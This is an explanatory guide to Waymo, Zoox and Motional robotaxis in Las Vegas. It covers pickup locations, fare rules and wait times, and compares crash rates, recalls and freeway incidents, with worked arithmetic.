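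McCarthy says Waymo riders can travel between the airport and anywhere in the 24-square-mile zone, rather than only to a short list of hotels. *Waymo扩大美国无人驾驶网约车服务版图，将拉斯维加斯纳入范围* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed Waymo's statement that riders could go to casinos, the Sphere and Allegiant Stadium. This should make Waymo more useful to guests at hotels that Zoox doesn't serve.

If a resort hasn't agreed to let Waymo in, the car may have to stop on a nearby street or at another property. Waymo's app shows the actual pickup point. On the Strip, walking a few hundred feet can mean crossing a pedestrian bridge or going through a casino.

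Waymo has no confirmed agreement with The Venetian, a large resort near the middle of the Strip. The hotel is inside Waymo's zone, so riders can reasonably try it as a destination, but Waymo may not have a reserved bay there. Zoox doesn't list The Venetian, but its stop at the Sphere is close by, and a pedestrian bridge connects the Sphere to the resort.

Motional uses casino pickup zones on the Strip, but the full list of hotels it serves is unconfirmed. This matters less for Motional riders than it would for Zoox riders, because Uber can send a human driver instead.

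### Allegiant Stadium and other venues

As the "Official Autonomous Ride-Hailing Partner" of Allegiant Stadium and the Raiders, Waymo has a dedicated pickup and dropoff area at the stadium for all games, concerts and major events.

Waymo called this the first partnership between a professional football team and an autonomous vehicle company. The pickup area changes how people get home, but other parts of the deal are plainly marketing. At every home game, one Waymo rider gets a VIP upgrade, and a "Kickoff Kid" program lets local children step onto the field.

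Even so, Waymo can't yet move much of a stadium crowd. If it sent 50 cars, each carrying four people and making three trips an hour, they would move 600 people an hour, or about 1% of a full stadium of 65,000. Traffic after a game would probably make three trips an hour impossible, and every other Waymo rider in the city would have to wait. The dedicated area will matter more if the fleet grows.

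It is unconfirmed whether the official partnership agreement keeps other robotaxi companies out of the stadium. Zoox doesn't list Allegiant Stadium as a destination, but it stops at Mandalay Bay and Luxor, across Interstate 15, and many fans already walk between those hotels and the stadium.

Zoox is stronger at two other venues, the Sphere and T-Mobile Arena, which hosts sports and concerts beside the New York-New York hotel. It said in August that riders would have designated pickup and dropoff areas at both. FOX 10 Phoenix found the arena among the destinations in Zoox's app in September, but Las Vegas Then and Now leaves it off its list. Perhaps Zoox activates that stop only for events, or the list groups it with the hotel.

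### On the Strip or around it?

Robotaxis drive on the Strip itself. A Review-Journal writer's 2025 Zoox ride from Resorts World to Topgolf went partly along it, and a photo in Fox Business's airport story shows a Zoox there, by the Luxor. Waymo's cars also drove on the Strip during mapping and supervised testing.

Robotaxis that use the Strip may not stay on it for a whole trip. Many resorts have garage and ride-hailing entrances at the side or back, which drivers reach from parallel roads such as Koval Lane to the east and Frank Sinatra Drive to the west. On busy nights, these roads are often quicker than the Strip. Exact robotaxi routes are unconfirmed and probably change with traffic and road closures, so a ride isn't a reliable way to see the lights.

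Robotaxi trips probably avoid Interstate 15. Motional's cars don't use freeways, and Waymo hasn't announced freeway trips for its Las Vegas riders. The 2025 federal conditions also kept Zoox off the interstate, but Zoox's current road limits are unconfirmed.

Staying off the freeway is only a small disadvantage on trips to or from the airport, because a car can get from the terminals to the center of the Strip on surface streets such as Swenson Street and Flamingo Road.

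### Example: from Terminal 3 to Bellagio

Suppose a visitor lands at Terminal 3 at two in the afternoon in early December, with one suitcase and a room at Bellagio.

Zoox is the simplest choice because anyone can download its app and book without an invitation. After collecting the suitcase, the visitor follows the Zoox signs to Level 0 outside baggage claim and requests a vehicle to Bellagio, which is on the list of stops. When the vehicle arrives, the visitor checks its license plate against the app, opens the doors from the phone, puts the suitcase on the floor and starts the ride on a screen inside. The ride ends at Zoox's Bellagio pickup point. The pickup point's exact location on the property is unconfirmed, so the visitor may have to walk some distance to the front desk.

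To ride with Waymo, a visitor needs an account that Waymo has admitted in Las Vegas, and possibly separate access to the airport. A visitor who downloads the app at baggage claim will probably only join a waitlist. Those with access go to the marked zone on the ground level and use the app to find the car. Bellagio is well inside Waymo's service area, but it is unconfirmed whether the car would stop on the resort's land or which entrance it would use.

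The visitor can't take Motional from the airport. An Uber ordered there will normally have a human driver, and it picks up in a different place, reached by going up to Level 2, crossing the bridge to the garage and taking the elevator to the Valet level. At Bellagio, the visitor could turn on autonomous rides in the Uber app and request a trip before 10 p.m. from the hotel's ride-hailing area. A Motional or Zoox might come, but a car with a human driver is more likely.

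## What does a ride cost, and how long is the wait?

In Las Vegas, Zoox prices rides in its own app to compete with the "comfort" tier of Uber and Lyft, while a Motional ride costs the same as an ordinary Uber. Waymo's prices change with demand, and its typical Las Vegas fare is unconfirmed. Riders have published very few robotaxi fares since Zoox began charging in August 2026. The clearest example is a $28 fare for a Zoox ride from the airport to Bellagio. That rider waited 35 minutes, and another waited 26 minutes for a Zoox on the Strip.

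### How each company sets its prices

Zoox starts with a base fare and adds charges for distance and time, as DeMattia, in *Zoox's Autonomous Pod Without A Steering Wheel Wants Your Money Now*, reports. Some destinations cost extra, and taxes may apply. Written out, the rule is:

fare = base fare + (rate per mile × miles) + (rate per minute × minutes) + destination fees + taxes

Zoox declined to give more details when it announced paid rides, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares* (2026). It shows riders the full price before they book. The price is based on the distance and time for the best route, so riders don't pay more if the vehicle takes a longer one. Presumably a traffic jam doesn't raise the price either, whereas it would in a metered taxi.

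In September 2025, Levinson told the Las Vegas Review-Journal only that Zoox expected to be competitive with other ride-hailing options. By August 2026, the company had named the comfort tier as its comparison. This usually means a newer, roomier car at 20% to 40% above the standard fare, according to The Star's *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). That range is only a rough guide. For one trip in Detroit, Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) lists Uber at about $52 for a standard car and $81 for Comfort, which is 56% more, and Lyft at $87 and $96, which is only 10% more.

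Waymo also charges for distance and time, with a minimum price per trip. Unlike Zoox, it says that the price depends on demand. Waymo's *Trip pricing* lists the time of the request, how busy the service is, and how many cars are available near the pickup and dropoff points as factors. Waymo may add tolls and fees, such as an airport access fee, and may charge riders who cancel late or don't reach the car in time. It bases the price on the most direct route and doesn't charge more if the car takes another one, but the price can change if the rider changes the destination during the trip.

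Waymo also has a $30 monthly membership, which *Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal* (Miller, 2026) doesn't recommend. Someone who takes six rides a month would have to save $5 on each to break even, so the membership makes little sense for a weekend visitor.

Motional riders pay the ordinary Uber price for the type of ride they request, and there is no sign that Uber adds a robotaxi surcharge. The total can exceed the upfront price, because Uber's *Fees and surcharges explained* lists separate charges for keeping a driver waiting and for some cancellations. It is unconfirmed whether the waiting charge applies when there is no driver.

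Requesting an UberX may also be a cheaper way to get a Zoox than using Zoox's own app, if Uber prices Zoox rides the way it prices Motional's. However, Uber may send a human driver instead.

### The rates on file with the state

Companies must include their rates in the permit applications they file with the NTA, according to the regulations reproduced by Justia. The Nevada Administrative Code's *Notification of base rates; prohibition on excessive rates during emergency* (2018), in a version current to the end of 2024, bars them from then charging "a greater, lesser or different compensation". This seems to rule out unfiled discounts as well as overcharging. Since Waymo's prices vary with demand, its filing presumably describes a formula or a range rather than one fixed rate per mile.

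The filed rates are unconfirmed. Waymo asked the Nevada Transportation Authority to keep some of its application confidential, though the request may not cover its rates. Riders should be able to find the rates anyway, because state law requires companies to publish them. Uber had a similar duty under the state's ride-hailing law, Nevada Revised Statutes *§ 706A.170* (2015), when Motional's cars still carried safety drivers.

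Riders could also estimate Zoox's rates from their receipts. The Nevada Legislature requires driverless companies to send each rider the trip's distance and duration and an itemized fare. Zoox's fare formula has three unknowns: the base fare, the rate per mile and the rate per minute. Receipts from three sufficiently different trips would therefore be enough to estimate them, as long as Zoox didn't change its rates in between. The estimates would be approximate because Zoox sets the price from the expected duration, while the receipt shows the actual one.

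Nevada also taxes driverless rides at 3% of the total fare, including surcharges and card fees, under the Nevada Revised Statutes section *Imposition and amount of tax on autonomous vehicle network companies*. The tax on a $28 fare is 84 cents, so it won't change which service is cheapest.

### The $28 ride to Bellagio

The rider who paid $28 writes for Las Vegas Then and Now and gives no date or time of day, but the trip can't have been before 3 September, when Zoox began serving the airport. The writer says an ordinary Uber or Lyft on this route usually costs about $20 plus a tip. The Zoox therefore cost about 40% more before tipping, which is at the top of the usual range for a comfort ride. The $28 may also have included an airport fee.

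A $28 Zoox ride costs $8 more than a $20 Uber or Lyft ride without a tip, and $4 more if the rider tips 20%. Las Vegas Then and Now calls Zoox "essentially at parity" with Uber and Lyft once riders count the tip, but that is a little generous to Zoox, since the prices would match only if the rider tipped $8, or 40%. Nevada's ride-hailing rules treat tips as voluntary (Nevada Legislature, 2026).

Taxis charge regulated flat fares from the airport to the Strip. The exact current fare to Bellagio is unconfirmed, but Las Vegas Then and Now says a taxi costs about the same as the Zoox. Most people tip taxi drivers, so the Zoox probably cost slightly less on this trip.

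Elsewhere in the city, taxis normally use a meter. The Nevada Taxicab Authority has let some companies test upfront prices for passengers who book through a ride-hailing app, partly to see how those prices compare with metered fares. In March 2026 it extended the test to 31 October. Whether the test continued after that is unconfirmed.

The $20 figure for Uber and Lyft is an unreliable benchmark. When Consumer Reports volunteers booked identical rides at roughly the same time, they got very different prices, and some of the advertised discounts were fake. In the Detroit example, Lyft's standard price was 67% higher than Uber's, a bigger gap than the one between Zoox and an ordinary ride to Bellagio. Average fares from other people's trips are therefore little help to a rider who wants the cheapest trip, who has to check several apps at the same moment.

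### One trip under each rule

There are too few fares to compare the three companies directly, but their pricing rules allow a rough example. Suppose UberX offers a weekday afternoon trip from Bellagio to the Wynn for $15, a price made up for this example. The comfort fares assume the usual increase of 20% to 40%.

| Ride | Fare | With a 20% tip |
|---|---:|---:|
| UberX with a human driver | $15 | $18 |
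| Uber Comfort with a human driver | $18 to $21 | $21.60 to $25.20 |
| Motional, requested as an UberX | $15 | No driver to tip |
| Zoox, through its own app | $18 to $21 | No driver to tip |
| Waymo | Rates unconfirmed | No driver to tip |

Motional is the cheapest option, but a rider may not get one. Zoox costs up to $3 more than an UberX with a tip, so visitors who usually order an UberX will find it a bit expensive. Those who would otherwise pay for the extra legroom of an Uber Comfort may save a few dollars with Zoox, once the Comfort driver's tip is included.

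Removing the driver doesn't necessarily make a ride much cheaper. Consumer Reports found that Uber and Lyft keep between 43% and 49.5% of each fare, which leaves the driver with roughly $10 to $11 of a $20 ride. Drivers use that share to pay for the car, its fuel or charging, cleaning and repairs. A robotaxi company has to cover those costs itself, along with sensors and remote staff. Zoox also has little reason to cut its prices while its app is turning riders away.

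### What Obi found in San Francisco

The best data on robotaxi prices come from San Francisco, where Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, collected nearly 90,000 offers in spring 2025. Waymo's average was $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, according to InsideEVs' *‘It’s More Expensive In SF’*. That made Waymo 31% more expensive than Uber and 41% more expensive than Lyft, and the gap widened at peak hours.

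If these averages exclude tips, adding a 20% tip would have raised the average cost of an Uber ride to $18.70 and cut Waymo's extra cost from $4.85 to $1.73.

The 31% difference isn't a reliable guide to prices in Las Vegas, since it varied even within California. InsideEVs cites an analysis of 6.3-mile trips in Los Angeles in which Waymo was slightly cheaper than UberX, averaging $23.09 compared with $23.81. Waymo's price also depends on how many people want a car and how many cars are nearby, and Waymo controls both in Las Vegas, where it decides whom to admit. The 2025 figures are also more than a year old.

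Obi published a follow-up in January 2026 that added Tesla. Tesla charged an average of $1.99 per kilometer in the San Francisco area, or about $3.20 per mile (Obi, 2026). That was less than half of what Waymo, Uber and Lyft charged, and Tesla's rides rarely cost more than $10.

Tesla was more likely subsidizing rides to attract customers than running its robotaxis cheaply. Its cars still had an employee aboard, yet it charged less than companies that also had to pay drivers. It could do the same in Las Vegas if it wants to fill a large fleet quickly. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) describes long waits as the tradeoff for these low prices.

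### How long riders have waited

Zoox waits were already a problem when the rides were free. Fortune (2026) reported that at least a couple of people were waiting at most stops along the Strip on 30 July 2026, and that the wait time shown to one rider kept changing, which made it hard to plan.

Charging for rides didn't get rid of the waits. On 5 September, Herger waited 26 minutes at the Aria for a Zoox to the Wynn. The trip took 13 minutes, from 1:07 p.m. to 1:20 p.m. The two hotels are about two miles apart, so walking at three miles an hour would have taken about as long as the wait and ride combined, though few people would want to walk that far in early September.

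Herger considered himself lucky that day, because the app had often shown no vehicles. The 35-minute wait at the airport suggests that the problem wasn't limited to one hotel. But these are only two trips, and at least the first was before Zoox expanded in November. Waits may have shortened since then if Zoox added vehicles, or lengthened if it spread the same number over a larger area.

Typical wait times for Waymo and Motional in Las Vegas are unconfirmed. A fair test would have people request Waymo, Zoox and Motional rides from the same hotel at the same time, on several days, and record the price, wait and trip time for each. No such test appears to have been published. Reviews that compare a Zoox in Las Vegas with a Waymo in Los Angeles or San Francisco can help in judging comfort, but they are little use for comparing waits because the traffic and fleets are so different.

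### Why small fleets mean long waits

With few cars, the nearest free one is likely to be farther away. If free cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest is about half the square root of the area per car. In Waymo's 24-square-mile zone, that is about half a mile with 24 free cars and about a mile with six. At 10 miles an hour, those distances take three and six minutes, and actual street routes take longer. Hotel driveways can add further delay because, as Heise's *Tried out* notes, they can get crowded in the evenings.

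That isn't enough to explain a 26-minute wait. A wait that long usually means that every car is busy and the rider has to wait for someone else's trip to end. Suppose each of 50 vehicles can complete two trips like Herger's an hour, including the drive to the rider, loading and unloading. The fleet can then serve 100 requests an hour. If 120 come in each hour, 20 people are still waiting after one hour and 40 after two. Someone who requests a ride at that point waits 24 minutes.

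A fleet of 500 working at the same rate would clear those 40 people in less than three minutes. The same small surplus of riders therefore causes much longer waits when the fleet is small, and in Las Vegas a single show letting out can create that surplus. Waits grow further when some cars are charging or being cleaned. An app can keep the line from growing by refusing new requests, which is probably what happened when Herger's app showed no vehicles.

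Each company handles excess demand differently. Waymo admits people gradually, so much of its queue is people waiting for an invitation rather than a car. It can also raise prices at busy times. Zoox lets anyone ride, and its published pricing rule doesn't mention demand. If its prices really don't rise when the Strip is busy, some riders will wait longer or give up. Uber can send a human driver when no robotaxi is close, so a rider who will accept either should rarely wait as long as Herger did.

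For someone with a flight to catch, paying a few dollars more for a Zoox than for an UberX matters little, but a wait that grows from 10 minutes to 35 could mean a missed plane. Until Zoox has more vehicles, riders going to the airport should request one early and be ready to switch to a taxi or an ordinary Uber.

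## How safe are the three services?

Waymo has strong evidence from other cities that its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Zoox and Motional don't publish the mileage figures that such a comparison needs. The fleets in Las Vegas are still too small, and the services too new, for local crashes to show how any of the three performs there. Waymo's published analysis runs through June 2026, before the company opened to the public in Las Vegas, and includes no miles from the city.

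### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Crash rates, measured as crashes per mile driven, are hard to compare between robotaxis and human drivers. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, whereas a person who scrapes a bumper in a parking garage rarely calls the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which are harder to overlook.

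Waymo estimates human crash rates from police-reported crashes and miles traveled in the counties where its cars operate. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes.

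Waymo counts the number of vehicles involved in crashes rather than the number of crashes. When two human drivers hit each other, both have crashed, so counting the collision once would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

The result is a human benchmark: the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Both counts include crashes regardless of fault, so when someone rear-ends a Waymo at a red light, the crash is added to Waymo's total.

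In June 2026, Waymo (2026) published results for more than 220 million driverless miles through the end of March. It later extended them to more than 270 million miles through June.

| Type of crash | Through March 2026 | Through June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% fewer | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
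| Pedestrian injured | 93% fewer | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist injured | 84% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclist injured | 84% fewer | 82% fewer |

The June figure means Waymo had about three serious crashes, 55 fewer than the 58 average drivers would have had. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

The results for individual areas show how much depends on the human drivers. These are the June figures for crashes with any injury, per million miles:

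| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |

Waymo's rate stays below one injury crash per million miles everywhere, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If Waymo drives as well in Las Vegas as it does elsewhere, its rate there should also be below one. Waymo's page doesn't yet include a human benchmark for Las Vegas, which is needed to tell how much better that rate would be than local drivers'.

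The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. Even a very careful driver can do little about being hit from behind, and the Strip has plenty of stop-and-go traffic. The low pedestrian figure is encouraging, though, for such a crowded place.

### What the insurers' study found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. They read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This removes trivial contacts without guessing how many crashes people don't report, though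 the judgments are subjective.

In the study, driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the true reduction was probably between 60% and 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, which is too little data to conclude much.

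Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS rates give a 76% reduction. The injury crash rates for human drivers differ much more, at 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's analysis.

Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would explain nearly all of the gap between the two benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but only a small part of it in San Francisco. Differences in geography probably explain most of the rest. The IIHS researchers compared Waymo with drivers across a region that includes Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars drive most.

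Waymo's choice of human drivers for comparison seems fairer for a city-center taxi. Waymo comes out ahead either way, but the size of its advantage depends on which drivers a researcher picks. The same choice will matter in Las Vegas, where driving on the Strip has little in common with driving in the suburbs.

The study isn't fully independent of Waymo, since the company supplied the mileage. Teoh and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo launches later, which include Las Vegas. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

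### What critics dispute

Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so its older miles may reflect a system that no longer exists (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo answers that recent miles make up a growing share of the total and that it evaluates every new version before release.

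Waymo is right about the recent miles. It drove about 51 million of its 271 million miles in April, May and June 2026. But Reimer's objection is stronger in Las Vegas, where most of Waymo's cars are Ojais. The van entered public service only in May 2026, so nearly all the miles in the analysis must come from Waymo's older fifth-generation system.

Other critics think human drivers are the wrong standard. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called it a "way too low" bar. Reimer wants robotaxis to be "magnitudes safer" than people before they expand.

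Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are now, and that nobody has the mileage figures needed to isolate sober, attentive drivers or taxi and ride-hailing drivers. A comparison with taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be the most useful one for a visitor choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary Uber.

Insurance claims are a partial substitute. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's claims over 25 million driverless miles with those of people driving newer cars, which tend to have better safety features. Waymo had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

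Driverless cars also have an advantage in injury statistics because they often travel empty. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the car. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers aboard. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Its better argument is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes were down by the same 82% as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain much of the difference.

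The correction for unreported crashes is also debatable, and Waymo concedes that the right figure may vary from place to place. Without the correction, the overall human benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

### Why local crashes can't settle it yet

Serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so it takes many miles of driving to show that robotaxis have fewer of them. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles by the end of March 2026 without a crash that caused a serious or fatal injury. Average drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, or 0.22 per million miles, but they would also have had a 30% chance of having none.

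If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is:

chance of no crash = e^(−rate × miles)

That chance falls to 5% when the rate multiplied by the miles reaches about 3. Waymo would therefore need to drive about 13.5 million miles (3 ÷ 0.222) without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than the rate for human drivers in Atlanta. By the end of June it had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious crash.

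Waymo opened in Las Vegas with a few dozen cars. If 50 cars each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 5,000 miles a day and take more than seven years to reach 13.5 million miles.

Both the daily mileage and the fleet size are assumptions. Waymo's national figures for February 2026 imply about 190 miles per car per day, which would cut the time to just under four years, but Las Vegas trips are short, so the local average may be lower. Fleet size makes a bigger difference. At 100 miles a day, the 1,000 cars that Waymo's permit allows would cover the same distance in four and a half months.

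The required distance could change too. At Phoenix's human rate of 0.10 serious crashes per million miles, Waymo would need 30 million miles, and at San Francisco's rate of 0.39 it would need fewer than eight million. One serious crash would raise the Atlanta requirement from 13.5 million miles to about 21 million, even if Waymo did nothing to cause it.

From 14 September to early December, 50 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have covered roughly 400,000 miles. At Atlanta's serious-crash rate, average human drivers would have a 91% chance of driving that far without a serious crash. Having no serious crashes in Las Vegas so far would therefore be almost no evidence that Waymo is safer than average human drivers.

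Less serious injuries are more common, so a comparison based on them should take less time. Measured against the rate for human drivers in Los Angeles, 50 cars would need to drive about 1.2 million miles without an injury crash, which would take eight months. Judging by its record elsewhere, Waymo would probably have at least one such crash in that time, and a single crash would extend the test to just over a year.

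### Why raw crash counts mislead

NHTSA collects crash reports from all robotaxi companies under a rule called the Standing General Order, and anyone can download them. Among Waymo, Zoox and Motional, the company with the fewest reports is not necessarily the safest.

Teoh and colleagues show why the raw number of crash records is a poor measure of safety. After they removed duplicates and updates, 1,692 records became 977 separate incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car, and those that happened off public roads or while a person was driving. Of the 736 left, 78% were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. NHTSA also changed the reporting thresholds in June 2025, so totals from before and after that date aren't comparable.

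Missing mileage data is the biggest obstacle to comparing the services' safety. Waymo had 488 incidents in the final sample and Zoox had 53, but Waymo was by far the larger operation. The federal rule doesn't require companies to report their mileage, and only Waymo published enough data for the researchers to calculate an incident rate.

### Zoox's record

Teoh and colleagues judged that 10 of Zoox's 53 incidents might have been serious enough to report to the police. Zoox's vehicle struck the other party in one of the 10. The driverless incidents in the study involved Waymo or Cruise, so Zoox's incidents appear to have happened with an employee aboard. They are therefore weak evidence of how safe the current service is.

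The Zoox crash most relevant to Las Vegas riders happened in the city on 8 April 2025, five months before the service opened to the public. The software of an empty Zoox robotaxi predicted that a car approaching from the side would keep moving. The car stopped, and the robotaxi braked too late to avoid it. Nobody was hurt. Zoox paused its driverless operations, changed the software and recalled 270 vehicles. Zoox had built fewer than 270 robotaxis, so the recall presumably included test cars.

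A recall of this kind is usually a software update, which the company often installs before it files the paperwork.

Zoox issued another recall in May 2025, after a person on an electric scooter collided with one of its robotaxis in San Francisco. In December 2025 it recalled 332 vehicles because they could cross the center line near intersections. Whether Zoox has issued more recalls in 2026 is unconfirmed. The number of recalls isn't a good measure of safety, since a company that reports problems promptly may have more recalls than one that doesn't.

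The April crash is an example of a prediction error, and such errors matter on the Strip, where cars constantly pull in and out of resort driveways. But one crash isn't enough to tell whether Zoox is safer than a human driver.

Zoox may already have enough data for a useful comparison with human drivers. It had covered more than three million miles in its four cities by early August 2026. Average drivers would have had about 11 injury crashes over that distance, based on Waymo's overall human benchmark, so a much lower number for Zoox would be some evidence that its service is safer. Zoox would first have to publish its miles by city and say how many were driverless.

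### Motional's record

Motional's crash record is harder to find. Teoh and colleagues put all companies other than Waymo, Cruise and Zoox into one group, which had 54 incidents. They don't say how many were Motional's, if any.

Motional's million autonomous miles in Las Vegas don't show how safe its cars are without a safety driver, because many of those miles may have been supervised. If a safety driver takes over just in time, there is no crash to report, so a good supervised record is partly the driver's achievement. Such a record still supports the case for removing safety drivers.

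Motional's public driverless service began only on 2 December and has no meaningful safety record yet. Even if two dozen cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would have covered less than 10,000 miles by 5 December. Based on Waymo's overall human benchmark, average drivers would have about a 96% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

### Waymo's freeway pause and November recalls

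Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, where the company had its most public trouble in 2026. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

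Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It kept testing on freeways with safety drivers and said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. Similar incidents in May led to the first pause and to the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation systems (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo began restoring freeway rides in late July, but its cars then drove into closed lanes again.

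Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One deals with closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars had entered 11 times since the start of October. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

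The other recall concerns intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

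The freeway pause has changed little for riders in Las Vegas, where Waymo hadn't offered freeway trips. It probably makes trips on Interstate 15 less likely in the near future.

The recall over hand signals matters more in Las Vegas because police often direct traffic after big events. Waymo has its own pickup area at Allegiant Stadium, where its cars may have to follow an officer's gestures while buses and crowds keep blocking the view.

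The newer vans in Las Vegas aren't exempt from these problems. The June recall shouldn't affect the Ojai, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, but the November recalls and a May recall over flooded roads cover both generations. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Summer storms can flood Las Vegas streets within minutes.

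More worryingly, some problems, including those with closed freeway lanes and school buses, have come back after Waymo said it had dealt with them. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations that NHTSA is now examining happened after the update. A completed recall is therefore a sign that Waymo has tried to fix a fault, but it takes a few months of driving to show whether the fix worked.

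These failures are consistent with Waymo's low crash rate, because a car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone never appears in injury statistics. Such an incident still endangers road workers, so the crash rate doesn't capture every risk.

### Incidents in Las Vegas since September

It is unconfirmed whether Waymo, Zoox or Motional has had a crash in Las Vegas since Waymo opened there on 14 September 2026. NHTSA's crash database is the best place to check, though it does not cover breakdowns or blocked driveways. Nevada also requires crash reports from permit holders, but these will take longer and stay confidential.

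Waymo's own figures will also lag, because it has been publishing each quarter's results almost three months after the quarter ends. Its next update would therefore include at most 17 days of public service in Las Vegas.

For a local crash in the federal database, it helps to check whether the car was driverless and which vehicle hit the other. In 53 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo wasn't the striking vehicle.
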